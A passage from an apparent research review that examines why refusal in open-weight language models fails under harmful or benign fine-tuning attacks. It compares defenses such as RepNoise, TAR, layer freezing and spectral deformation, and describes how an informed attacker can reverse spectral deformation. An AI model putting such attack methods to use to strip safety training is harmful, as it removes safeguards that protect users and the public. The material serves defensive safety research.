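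Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most defenses delay an attack instead of preventing it. Their curves suggest that the delay is often short. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, in the same part of training as it did for the undefended model.

The timing is only approximate, however, because the learning rate was still increasing during the first 337 steps. An attacker with a shorter schedule might need much less training than the curves suggest. The experiments also used only one seed each, which is a serious limitation given what happened with RepNoise.

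The final scores on Llama-3.1 provide little evidence about the account on their own. If one model reached a harmfulness of 0.5 after 50 steps and another after 500, both could be at 0.52 by step 3,375. The tenfold difference in resistance would be visible in the curves but not in the final scores. The early rise in most runs is therefore more worrying than the final scores for anyone who hopes these defenses made the models much less fragile.

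### Knowledge the model never had

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters the pretraining data of open models. If a model never sees text about a dangerous subject, it has no knowledge of that subject to suppress, and an attacker has to teach it. With RepNoise or TAR, the attacker seems mostly to have recovered knowledge the model already had.

A filtered model lacks certain knowledge, but its refusal could be as easy to remove as any other model's. It could recognize a question about a pathogen as harmful and refuse it, then comply after ten fine-tuning examples but give a poor answer because of the missing knowledge. The attack would succeed on a test that counts refusals and fail on a test of expert knowledge. Neither result would show whether the separation between harmful and harmless prompts controls how long refusal lasts.

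Filtering also does little to prevent harms that require no special knowledge. A model that can write a polite email has most of the abilities needed to write a threatening one. Hossain and colleagues treat the two kinds of safeguard separately for reasons like this, and test only refusal.

### Did the geometry revert, or did the attack go around it?

A failed defense counts against the separability account only if refusal broke down while the representation geometry created by the defense stayed in place. The re-tests mostly report harmfulness and general ability, which look the same whether the attack left that geometry intact or undid it first.

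The 100 harmless examples that broke RepNoise contained no harmful answers, so they didn't directly train the model to rebuild its old activations on such answers. This makes it somewhat more likely that the attack bypassed the noising rather than undoing it. But fine-tuning on one kind of text also changes activations on other kinds, so it could have undone the noising as a side effect.

Six differently defended versions of Llama-3.1 had nearly identical scores after the attack. The attack might have erased the differences between them, but the scores might equally reflect a limit on how harmful this attack can make this model. The undefended version reached almost the same score, and two models can reach the same limit with very different activations.

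TAR raises another possibility, that the geometry never protected the model. An attack that starts with huge gradients can fail because its first updates do too much damage, while an attack with smaller first updates can succeed from the same activations. Anyone who measured only the released model and the outcome of the first attack could credit the geometry for the attack's failure when the cause was a badly chosen learning-rate schedule.

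Finding out wouldn't take much new training. Zloczower and colleagues saved each model at 21 points, and running a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts through those checkpoints would show whether Cohen's $d$ and the refusal direction had returned to their undefended values before refusal failed. The five shuffled attacks on RepNoise may be even more useful because they start from the same weights and use the same examples. If the separation changed only in the runs that succeeded, that would be some of the best evidence so far for the account. If it changed equally in the successful and failed runs, something else determined which attacks worked.

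## What a successful attack leaves in the activations

Several research groups have examined activations in models after refusal had failed, mostly in ordinary chat models with no special defense. They usually find that harmful and harmless prompts still produce distinguishable activations, so an attack can remove refusal without erasing that difference. This rules out the simplest version of the separability account, in which refusal lasts until the activations for the two kinds of prompt merge. The account could still be right in another form, because the separation at release could still determine how much training an attack needs.

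### The probe still works

The most thorough study is *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on six safe models, attacked the models, and then applied the probes unchanged. They drew 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single dataset because prompts from different sources are too easy to tell apart. Word counts alone separate the popular prompt sets AdvBench and Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992.

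On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC across four depths was 0.892 to 0.997 after attacks with 5 to 100 harmful examples. Across all six models, it was 0.750 to 0.995 after 100 examples, when almost no refusals remained. In 67 of 72 combinations of model, depth and training run, the probe still beat a classifier that used only the words in the prompt.

These figures somewhat overstate the probes' performance, because Lee and colleagues fitted the probes to the same 400 prompts they tested them on. On new prompts, the AUROC for attacked Llama models was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for the classifier based on word counts. Part of that drop is normal when testing on new data, but at the low end the probe is only slightly better than the word-based classifier.

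Most of what survives probably comes from pretraining, since the base models already reached 0.907 to 0.944 without any safety training.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports a similar result for three models used for coding. After training on 300 harmful examples, they complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test, yet probes in the late layers still had AUROCs above 0.97. The researchers trained new probes on each attacked model. This is an easier test than reusing a fixed probe, because a new probe can find the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts even if the attack has moved it far.

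*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows that a probe can still separate safe from unsafe prompts after the direction between them has rotated considerably. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them to later models built from those base models. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If rotation were the only change, a fixed probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation. A rotation of 30° would reduce a Cohen's $d$ of 4 to about 3.5, which for normally distributed scores lowers AUROC from 0.998 to 0.993. None of these models had undergone a fine-tuning attack, but the same calculation applies to attacked models.

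(A weaker piece of evidence comes from *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which sorts activations into regions. All 68 harmful prompts that Gemma-2-2B refused and an unattacked Llama-3.1-8B answered fell in Llama regions containing only harmful prompts. This is less striking than it sounds, since at Llama's best-separated layer every harmful prompt does.)

### A shift that AUROC can't detect

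AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when they all shift by the same amount. Suppose two harmless prompts score −2 and −1, two harmful ones score 1 and 2, and the probe labels any prompt that scores above 0 as harmful. AUROC is 1 and every label is correct. If an attack lowers all four scores by 3, the harmless prompts score −5 and −4 and the harmful ones −2 and −1. AUROC and Cohen's $d$ are unchanged, but the probe now labels every prompt harmless, and its accuracy falls to one half.

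In the attacked models, the fixed probe with its original threshold was 50% to 95% accurate, and in 49 of the 72 cases it was at most 60% accurate. Accuracy tended to be lower the further the average score had moved (rank correlation −0.80). On a test set with two harmful prompts for every harmless one, accuracy was sometimes only 33%, which is what a classifier gets by labeling everything harmless. In those cases, the attack had moved the harmful prompts' scores to the harmless side of the threshold.

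Lee and colleagues partly corrected for the shift without using any harmful prompts, by setting a new threshold that only 5% of a sample of harmless prompts exceeded. On new prompts for Llama, this raised average accuracy from 60% to 71%, with harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally. The new threshold helps anyone using the probe as a monitor, but it doesn't make the model refuse again.

The shift itself may disable refusal. If later layers trigger a refusal only when an activation exceeds some fixed level, lowering every activation would turn refusal off without bringing the harmful and harmless groups closer together. The separability account might then still hold in a modified form, where refusal depends on the harmful group's position as well as its distance from the harmless group.

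The evidence for this is thin, though. Refusal may not depend on the direction a probe finds. Lee and colleagues also tried adding the clean model's refusal direction back into attacked models, which should roughly undo a shift along that direction. On Llama, the best of many settings brought refusal back to only 37%, compared with 92% before the attack. One setting on Qwen2.5-14B restored refusal to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.

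### Patching refusal back in

Replacing the full activations works much better than adding one direction. Lee and colleagues ran the clean and attacked versions of a model on the same text. They overwrote the attacked model's activations at one layer with the clean model's, first for the whole prompt and then for each new token of the answer. The attacked model's remaining layers then processed these clean activations.

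In Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, refusal recovered sharply when the patch moved from layer 12 to layer 15. Patching in clean activations at layer 12 restored refusal to at most 5%, compared with 77% to 91% at layer 15 and 90% to 93% at layer 18. Patching too early fails because the clean activations still have to pass through damaged layers. From about layer 15 on, the attacked model's upper layers can still produce a refusal if they receive the right input.

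Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer where patching recovers at least half of the refusal rate that patching at the last layer achieves. After an attack with 100 examples, this depth was between 47% and 81% of the way through the network, depending on the model. In all six models, it was deeper than after the smallest attack that worked.

A clean activation might trigger refusal just because it doesn't belong in the attacked model. To check this, Lee and colleagues also patched in clean activations from other prompts. These are the refusal rates on Llama, which refused nothing without a patch:

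| Source of the clean activations | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 0% | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| Another harmful prompt | 0% | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
| A harmless prompt | 0–3% | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

Patching in activations from harmless prompts had almost no effect, so disruption alone doesn't explain why the patch works. Activations from another harmful prompt worked about half the time in the middle of the network and nearly always at layer 27. By that layer, the activations seem to carry a general instruction to refuse that no longer depends much on the request.

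The attacked model's activations still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but its upper layers don't produce a refusal from these activations. The same layers do produce a refusal when given the clean model's activations, so refusal must depend on some property of the clean activations that AUROC doesn't measure.

The difference between clean and attacked activations is simpler in some models than in others. Lee and colleagues patched in only the strongest direction of that difference. On OLMo-2-13B, this recovered 89% to 100% of the effect of the full patch. On Llama, it recovered 0% to 39%, depending on the layer and the attack. A defense that protects one direction might therefore suit OLMo much better than Llama.

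### Why freezing those layers doesn't save refusal

Freezing the layers up to the transition depth during fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples failed to preserve refusal in the other five models, as it had in Llama. None of the six refused more than 4% of harmful requests afterward. This defense assumes that damage to those layers stops the model from refusing, and like RefusalGuard, it requires the provider to control the training run.

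In further patching on Llama, the transition was at layer 15 without freezing. Freezing layers 0 to 17 moved it to layer 27 or 28, and patching had no useful effect through layer 24. The weight changes in this attack were smaller overall than in the unrestricted attack, but larger in each matrix that the attacker could still train. With only layers 0 to 5 frozen, the transition stayed at layer 15, so the damage moves only when the frozen layers include its usual location.

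The freezing experiment is stronger evidence against the separability account than any probe score. In the frozen layers, the attacked model computes the same activations on a prompt as the clean model. Its AUROC, Cohen's $d$, refusal direction and probe thresholds are therefore unchanged through layer 17, yet it stops refusing. Patching had shown that damage in the lower layers was enough to remove refusal when the upper layers could still produce a refusal from clean activations. The freezing experiment shows that training can also change the upper layers until they no longer do so. A defender of the account would have to argue that only the geometry in the later layers matters.

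Refusal rates alone overstate how harmful these models became. Across the six frozen runs, 30% of answers were not explicit refusals but were also not classified as unsafe by a separate safety model, compared with 7% after the unrestricted attacks. Many of these answers repeated the request and then warned that it was illegal or unethical. Freezing reduced the share of unsafe answers from 89–95% to 23–63% on OLMo-2-13B, but only from 94–98% to 89–92% on Llama.

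Freezing does help when the attack is small. The table shows refusal rates after attacks with few examples, including a control that froze equally many layers at the other end of the network:

| Model | Harmful examples | No freezing | Layers up to the transition frozen | Same number frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
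| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

Freezing clearly helped on OLMo-2-7B and Llama, though on Llama it had stopped working by 25 examples. It helped less on Tulu. On Yi, the control did almost as well, so the benefit there may come from training fewer layers rather than from protecting the right ones. The attacks on OLMo-2-13B with five and ten examples failed even without freezing, so freezing can't be tested against small attacks on that model.

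A more realistic case is a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples of an ordinary task, with some harmful ones mixed in. When 5% were harmful, the frozen model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned the task, while the unfrozen model refused at most 10%. When 15% were harmful, the frozen model refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing can therefore protect against accidental contamination, but an attacker can overcome it by using more harmful data.

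These results don't depend much on how Lee and colleagues chose the layers. They also tested SPPFT, an earlier defense that freezes a band of middle layers its developers identified as important for safety. On the four models with published bands, refusal after the attack was between 0% and 19%, about the same as when they froze an equally wide band elsewhere. Another approach removes the two strongest directions from each weight update after training. It restored refusal on four models after short attacks, but worked less well after longer training and failed against an attacker who had planned for it.

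### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it. The paper compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token after it.

The prompts that the model handled wrongly were the most informative. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations close to those of harmful requests it refused. A few tokens later, at the end of the template, their activations were closer to those of harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern.

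Zhao and colleagues also tested what each direction does, because a difference in grouping could still reflect two versions of one signal. They described a user's request to the model, such as making a cake, and told it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for a cake from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though this direction makes models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1.

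This test can distinguish refusing from judging something harmful because the two call for opposite answers. If the harmfulness direction only made the model more likely to refuse, it should have pushed the answer toward "No".

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness signal barely changed. They propose using it as a built-in filter called Latent Guard. On Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts based on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. If the signal survives an attack, a company serving a fine-tuned model could use it to block harmful requests even after the model has stopped refusing. But a filter calibrated before fine-tuning might let nearly everything through afterward because of the threshold shift that Lee and colleagues found.

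The probes that Lee and colleagues used predicted harmfulness, so they say little about the state of the refusal signal.

### Compliance overtakes refusal in the late layers

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues argue that safety training mostly teaches a model to route its existing representations of harm to refusals, and that fine-tuning disrupts this routing. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B extra refusal training until attacks on a standard set of harmful requests never succeeded. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then raised the attack success rate to 59.6% or 85.7%, depending on how much extra refusal training it had received.

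To follow the decision through the network, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the activations at each layer. The refusal margin at a layer is the highest score for any word that typically starts a refusal minus the highest score for any word that typically starts a compliant answer. If refusal scores 10 and compliance 6, the margin is 4 and the model refuses.

After benign fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher, so the margin (refusal minus compliance) never became positive. For instance, if the refusal score is 9 and the compliance score is 12, the margin is −3 and the model complies, even though its refusal score has hardly changed.

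Guo and colleagues then patched activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins. Patching at the final layer restored 96.9% of the difference in margin between the two models, and the reverse patch stopped the safe model from refusing. They conclude that the final layer controls whether the model refuses.

The 96.9% figure is weaker evidence for that than it seems. Only a normalization step and the output layer follow the final layer, so a patch there carries over almost all of the safe model's prediction and should restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage lies. Lee and colleagues treat essentially the same patch as a ceiling and measure all other patches against it.

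The finding that patches at earlier layers had less effect is more informative. But Guo and colleagues patched only one token position, so later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's activations at the other positions. Lee and colleagues replaced the activations at every position, which may be why they could restore refusal from the middle of the same model. The two studies also used different training data and methods, so the damage may really have been in different places.

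Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. If the curvature along some direction is $\lambda$, a small step of size $\alpha$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\alpha^2$. In one matrix of the final layer, benign fine-tuning multiplied the curvature by 11.2 for refusals and by 1.2 for science questions. They think this sensitivity helps explain why refusal breaks so easily.

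The higher curvature estimate could also result from the break. Guo and colleagues estimate curvature from the squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. The gradient with respect to the correct token's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. This gradient is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.9 when $p$ is 0.1, so a model that has stopped refusing will tend to have a much higher curvature estimate for that reason alone.

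The best support for the routing account is probably how easily refusal comes back. Training on only ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. Without any training, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.85% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the other. Ten examples can't teach a model to recognize every kind of harm, so it must still have been able to recognize most of them. However, Guo and colleagues don't report whether the repaired models also refused more harmless requests, and a model that refuses everything would also have a 0% attack success rate.

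Refusal can also fail after the answer has started. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* grouped 110 harmful requests by how likely an attacked model was to begin with a refusal. That probability was above 0.9 for 32 of the requests, but the model still went on to give harmful content for 22 of those 32. Measurements at the first token, like the refusal margin, would miss these failures.

### Does the separation blur after all?

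Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning lowers the separation between harmful and harmless prompts across most layers. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, report a similar loss in guard models, which are trained to flag harmful requests for other systems. (They are a different group from the one behind *TAMPERBENCH*.) The studies differ in what they measured:

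| Study | Fine-tuning data | Measure of separation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Harmful | AUROC of a fixed probe | 0.750–0.995 |
| *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* | Harmful | AUROC of a new probe | Above 0.97 in late layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmless | Two-dimensional plot | Groups clearly separate |
| Tan and colleagues | Harmless or partly harmful | Gap relative to spread in all directions | Lower in most layers |
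| Hossain, Puppala and colleagues | Harmless | Gap relative to spread in all directions | Lower in two models, slightly higher in one |

Both reports of blurring divide the gap between the groups by their combined spread in all directions, while a probe uses only one direction. Suppose the group means are 4 units apart and every activation lies on the line through them, 1 unit to either side of its own group's mean. The ratio, as Tan and colleagues define it, is then 4. If fine-tuning also spreads each group by 3 units at right angles to that line, each activation is about 3.16 units from its mean and the ratio falls to 1.26, but a probe along the line still separates the groups perfectly.

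The same ratio could also result from a real loss of separability. If the gap shrinks from 4 to 1.26 and the spread stays at 1, the ratio is again 1.26, but AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. A lower ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether harmful prompts have become harder to distinguish or their activations have become more varied in ways that don't affect separability. Tan and colleagues also averaged activations over all tokens, which mixes the positions where Zhao and colleagues found different signals.

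Their other measurement is easier to reconcile with the rest. When they decoded answers directly from intermediate layers of the fine-tuned model, few were refusals. This would be expected from Guo and colleagues' results, because a refusal signal that is still present but weaker than compliance produces no refusals.

The guard-model results are mixed. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and the distance between its harmful and harmless activations fell from about 12 to zero. All its answers were off-topic or incoherent, so training seems to have broken the model completely rather than just weakened this distinction. LlamaGuard-3's separation score fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which looks more like a simple weakening. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, while its separation score rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. The behavioral test had only 20 harmful prompts, so WildGuard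 went from seven refusals to one, but this result is consistent with the probe studies.

Differences in metric explain much of the conflict, but probably not all of it. For bell-shaped scores, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a Cohen's $d$ of about 2.3, and 0.75 to a $d$ of about 1. The worst cases in the study by Lee and colleagues may have lost more than half their separation along the probe's direction. Rotation could account for some of that loss, and training a new probe on the same models would show how much. Computing AUROC, $d$ and the ratio on the same attacked models would be an easy way to settle the question, but nobody seems to have done it.

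Even if the blurring is real, it may be a side effect of training rather than the reason refusal fails. When the first 18 layers of Llama were frozen, no blurring could occur in them, but fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still removed almost every refusal.

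## Changing resistance without changing separability

Lee and colleagues froze layers, which kept activations fixed in only part of the network. Rosati and colleagues introduce spectral deformation (SpecDef), which leaves almost all of a model's activations unchanged, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Before release, the developer rescales some of the weights so that the model computes the same function but ordinary fine-tuning no longer works on it.

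SpecDef comes close to showing that two models can separate harmful prompts in the same way even though one takes far more training to break. That is one of the two results that would seriously weaken the separability account. Two other 2026 studies describe models that get the same probe scores but lose their refusals at different speeds. Their evidence is weaker because the probes' task was so easy.

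### Same output, different training

Take a model with one input $x$ and two weights that computes $a \cdot b \cdot x$. With $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ or $(100, 0.01)$, it returns $x$ either way, but training treats the two versions very differently. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the model already gives the right answer at $x = 1$. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to $a$ and $b$ form a matrix called the Hessian:

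$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest curvature of the loss is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, $a^2 + b^2$. It is 2 for the first version and about 10,000 for the second. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by this curvature, so the largest stable learning rate falls from 1 to 0.0002.

A probe separates harmful from harmless prompts equally well in both versions. Suppose harmful prompts have a mean $x$ of 5, harmless ones a mean of 1, and both groups a standard deviation of 1. The inner activation $bx$ then has means of 5 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first version, and means of 0.05 and 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01 in the second. Cohen's $d$ is 4 in both, and AUROC is also the same.

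The lower maximum learning rate doesn't by itself slow the training of $a$ and $b$, because their combined gradient grows with the curvature. A learning rate of 0.0001 in the second version changes the output about as much per step as a rate of 0.5 in the first. But it does slow the training of the model's other weights. Suppose the model computes $abx + c$, and an attacker trains it on $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ to raise every answer by 1. Only $c$ has to change, and its curvature is 1 in both versions. At a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the error. At 0.0001, halving it takes about 6,900 steps.

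Real training also has a lower limit on the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models learn nothing at rates below about $10^{-6}$. If the largest stable rate is below the smallest useful one, no learning rate works.

In a language model, the quantities to rescale are the singular values of a weight matrix, the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a number $\alpha$ and inserts a layer next to each matrix that cancels the extra stretching. Only the activations between each matrix and the inserted layer change. The residual stream stays the same apart from rounding, and so do its AUROC, Cohen's $d$, refusal direction and response to ablation. A test of the separability account should match these properties between the original and modified models, and SpecDef does so by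 construction.

The theory behind the defense is a lower bound on the largest singular value of the Hessian, $s_H$:

$$s_H \ge c_1 c_2\, s_A\, s_B\, s_C.$$

Here $s_B$ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix that the developer rescales, and $s_A$ and $s_C$ are singular values of two matrices from the rest of the network. The cosines $c_1$ and $c_2$ measure how closely the three matrices align in the directions they stretch. If they align poorly, the cosines are near zero and enlarging $s_B$ may have little effect. SpecDef therefore enlarges several singular values in several matrices, which gives more chances of good alignment.

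### What happened to the attacks

In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues scaled the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices. Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful BeaverTails examples with three random seeds. They stopped a run once a classifier flagged more than 60% of the answers as harmful or the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. They counted doubled perplexity as a successful defense because an attacker wants a working model.

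The table gives the average harmfulness at the end of the run and the number of steps:

| Learning rate | No rescaling | $\alpha$ = 1,000 | $\alpha$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁶ | 62% after 293 steps | 67% after 33 steps | 4% after 10 steps |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 69% after 96 steps | 60% after 13 steps | 2% after 10 steps |
| 1×10⁻⁵ | 65% after 63 steps | 62% after 13 steps | 3% after 10 steps |
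| 3×10⁻⁵ | 75% after 40 steps | 25% after 10 steps | 3% after 10 steps |

With $\alpha$ at one million, perplexity had doubled in every run by the first check, at step 10. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, it doubled in at least one of the three runs at each learning rate, and the other runs may have become harmful sooner. The classifier can mistake garbled text for harmful text, so the averages in that column are hard to interpret. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that moderate rescaling can speed up an attack and say that SpecDef is meant for large values of $\alpha$.

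The same pattern appeared in a 20-billion-parameter model under LoRA. Without the defense, the attack needed 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, every run collapsed within ten steps. Optimizers that adjust to curvature didn't get around the defense either, though Muon came closest.

These attacks failed because they wrecked the model, not because they needed more time. The main experiments don't go below a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where undefended models had stopped learning, so they don't show how slowly a rescaled model would learn below that rate. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning, which makes it a poor choice for a developer who wants others to build on the model. But it is an unusually clean test of the separability account, because the activations at release can't explain any of the difference in resistance.

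In a side experiment on RepNoise, the published model's harmfulness was still only 0.098 after 2,597 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Rosati and colleagues then rescaled that model with $\alpha$ at 1,000, and its harmfulness reached 0.705 in 40 steps, with no collapse in any of the three runs. Rescaling did not change the residual stream, so any changes RepNoise had made to those activations were still in place when the attack began, but they weren't enough to protect the model.

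Rosati and colleagues suggest that RepNoise may work by lowering curvature, which rescaling would reverse. That fits how the model behaved without rescaling, when a higher learning rate also overcame the defense. At 3×10⁻⁵, the attack succeeded in 63 steps, compared with 40 for the undefended Llama. At the intermediate rates, RepNoise roughly doubled the number of steps. (The comparison is rough because the two models may not share the same starting point.)

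### What an informed attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues themselves prove that SpecDef offers little security against someone who knows how it works. They first show that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit if inputs are bounded and the nonlinear parts of the network can't amplify signals much. Any defense that preserves the model's function and relies on arbitrarily high curvature must therefore put large singular values somewhere in the weights.

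They then show that an attacker can shrink those values, also without changing what the model computes. If the largest singular value is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$, but then has to train a model about $k$ times as large. The size of that model grows in proportion to $k$, while the developer has to raise $M$ exponentially to keep up. Suppose training works again once the largest value is down to 10. With $M$ at one million, the attacker needs a $k$ of 6. If the developer makes $M$ a thousand times larger, the attacker needs a $k$ of 9, only 50% more.

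A test on a 360-million-parameter model gave similar results. SpecDef had more than doubled the model's size. Undoing it then took about four times as many parameters with $\alpha$ at 100,000, six times at one million and ten times at ten million. At the highest setting, the average training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This would discourage a casual user but hardly a determined attacker. Rosati and colleagues recommend such methods only against accidental loss of safety.

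Like the defense, the countermeasure preserves the function the model computes, so it is also relevant to the separability account. Resistance rises when the developer rescales the weights and falls when the attacker reverses the effect, while the residual stream separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in the same way throughout.

A defender of the account could object that rescaling is artificial and reasonably restrict the account to models with ordinary weights. Activations would then determine fragility only when the scale of the weights relative to the attacker's learning rate stays roughly constant. Nobody has shown that this relative scale is roughly constant across the models researchers have compared, and the RepNoise experiment suggests that a defense can change it by accident.

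### Models that a probe can't tell apart

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, altered three small chat models to test safety audits. The altered models refused direct harmful requests at least as often as the originals. A probe trained on each original and not retrained had an AUROC of about 1 on both versions. But harmful fine-tuning brought the altered models to 80% compliance within 5 steps, compared with an average of 10 steps for the original Gemma, 17 for Llama and 25 for Qwen. The researchers tested compliance only every five steps, so the altered models may have broken sooner. The altered models also broke before the originals when the attack used harmful data from a source that wasn't used to build them.

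The probe separated refusals from compliant answers to the same harmful requests, and activations on two such different kinds of text are easy to tell apart in almost any chat model. It didn't measure whether activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the result doesn't conflict with the separability account as it first appears to. The study shows that this particular probe is a bad guide to fragility, and Jiang and colleagues claim only that such models can exist, not that they are common.

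The probe in Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, did read prompts. (This is a different group from the one behind *DataShield*.) They compared two ways of giving Llama-3-8B safety training. One version learned to answer harmful requests with fixed refusal sentences. The other learned from a method called NEST, whose training answers explain what is wrong with the particular request. Both versions then trained on harmless math problems:

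| Safety training | Refusals before math training | Refusals after math training | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 60.6% | 16.2% | About 99.7% |
| NEST | 67.7% | 34.2% | About 99.7% |

The NEST version kept about half of its refusals and the other version kept about a quarter, although probes separated harmful and harmless prompts equally well in both. Probes were just as accurate on the base model, which had no safety training.

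The harmful prompts all came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, and Lee and colleagues could separate these two datasets almost perfectly by counting words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have detected topic or phrasing. An accuracy of 99.7% means about two errors in 600 prompts, so the two models could still have quite different values of $d$.

They argue that a fixed refusal is an outlier among the model's responses, and that it is easy both to learn and to overwrite because it hardly depends on the request. This explanation doesn't depend on how prompts separate. Starting from the same model, the gradient at the output layer was about eight times as large for a fixed refusal as for a natural answer (58.56 compared with 7.34), so fixed refusals required a much larger change to what the model already did.

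A further experiment, using safe answers that a model had generated itself, supports this. One version of the model was trained on the safe answers to which the original model assigned the highest probability, and another on those with the lowest. The first version gave harmful answers slightly more often before harmless fine-tuning (14.8% compared with 12.9%) but less often afterward (58.6% compared with 65.8%). A safer starting point therefore can't explain its advantage, but the advantage is small, at about seven points, and the two sets of training answers may also have differed in length and variety.

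### Fragility in the weights

If activations at release don't fix how long refusal lasts, the obvious place to look is the weights and the loss surface, meaning how the loss changes as training moves the weights. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues propose that safety depends heavily on a small set of directions in weight space. If $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, the loss of safety is approximately

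$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the model's probabilities for safe answers. If a model has two weights and $F$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, an update of (0.1, 1) causes 1 unit of damage, while an equally large update of (1, 0.1) causes about 50. Two datasets can therefore move the weights equally far and do very different amounts of damage.

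Springer and colleagues argue that harmless training drifts into the sensitive directions, even though these are few and a model has billions of weights, because the gradient changes direction as the weights move. Under their assumptions, the drift along these directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of the drift. Damage therefore grows with at least the fourth power of time, so doubling the training time in the early phase multiplies the damage by at least 16. This would explain why refusal can seem to fail suddenly. The experiments tested only whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions and whether overlap with them correlates with harm, not the growth law itself.

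To measure that overlap, they compress the weight change $\Delta W$ of each module with a random projection $P$ and compute

$$\text{OS} = (P\,\text{vec}(\Delta W))^\top F\,(P\,\text{vec}(\Delta W)),$$

where vec lists the entries of a matrix as one long vector and $F$ is now the Fisher matrix after the same projection. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and graded the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. When they trained all the weights, the overlap score was low for ordinary harmless data and high for harmful data. It was also high for bad medical and financial advice, which contains no openly harmful requests but damages safety nearly as much.

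The overlap score failed in the case where it would have been most useful. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 100 random Alpaca examples raised harmfulness from 1.11 to 1.76, while 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier method had picked out as dangerous raised it to 3.70. The score didn't clearly distinguish the second set from harmless data. It also showed no clear relationship with harm under LoRA, which many of the attacks on defended models used. Springer and colleagues attribute the first failure to noise from the projection and the second to the way LoRA changes a model's weights.

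Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, but in these experiments they computed it from the weight changes of models that had already been fine-tuned, so they were diagnosing the effects of fine-tuning rather than predicting them.

### Steep and flat surfaces

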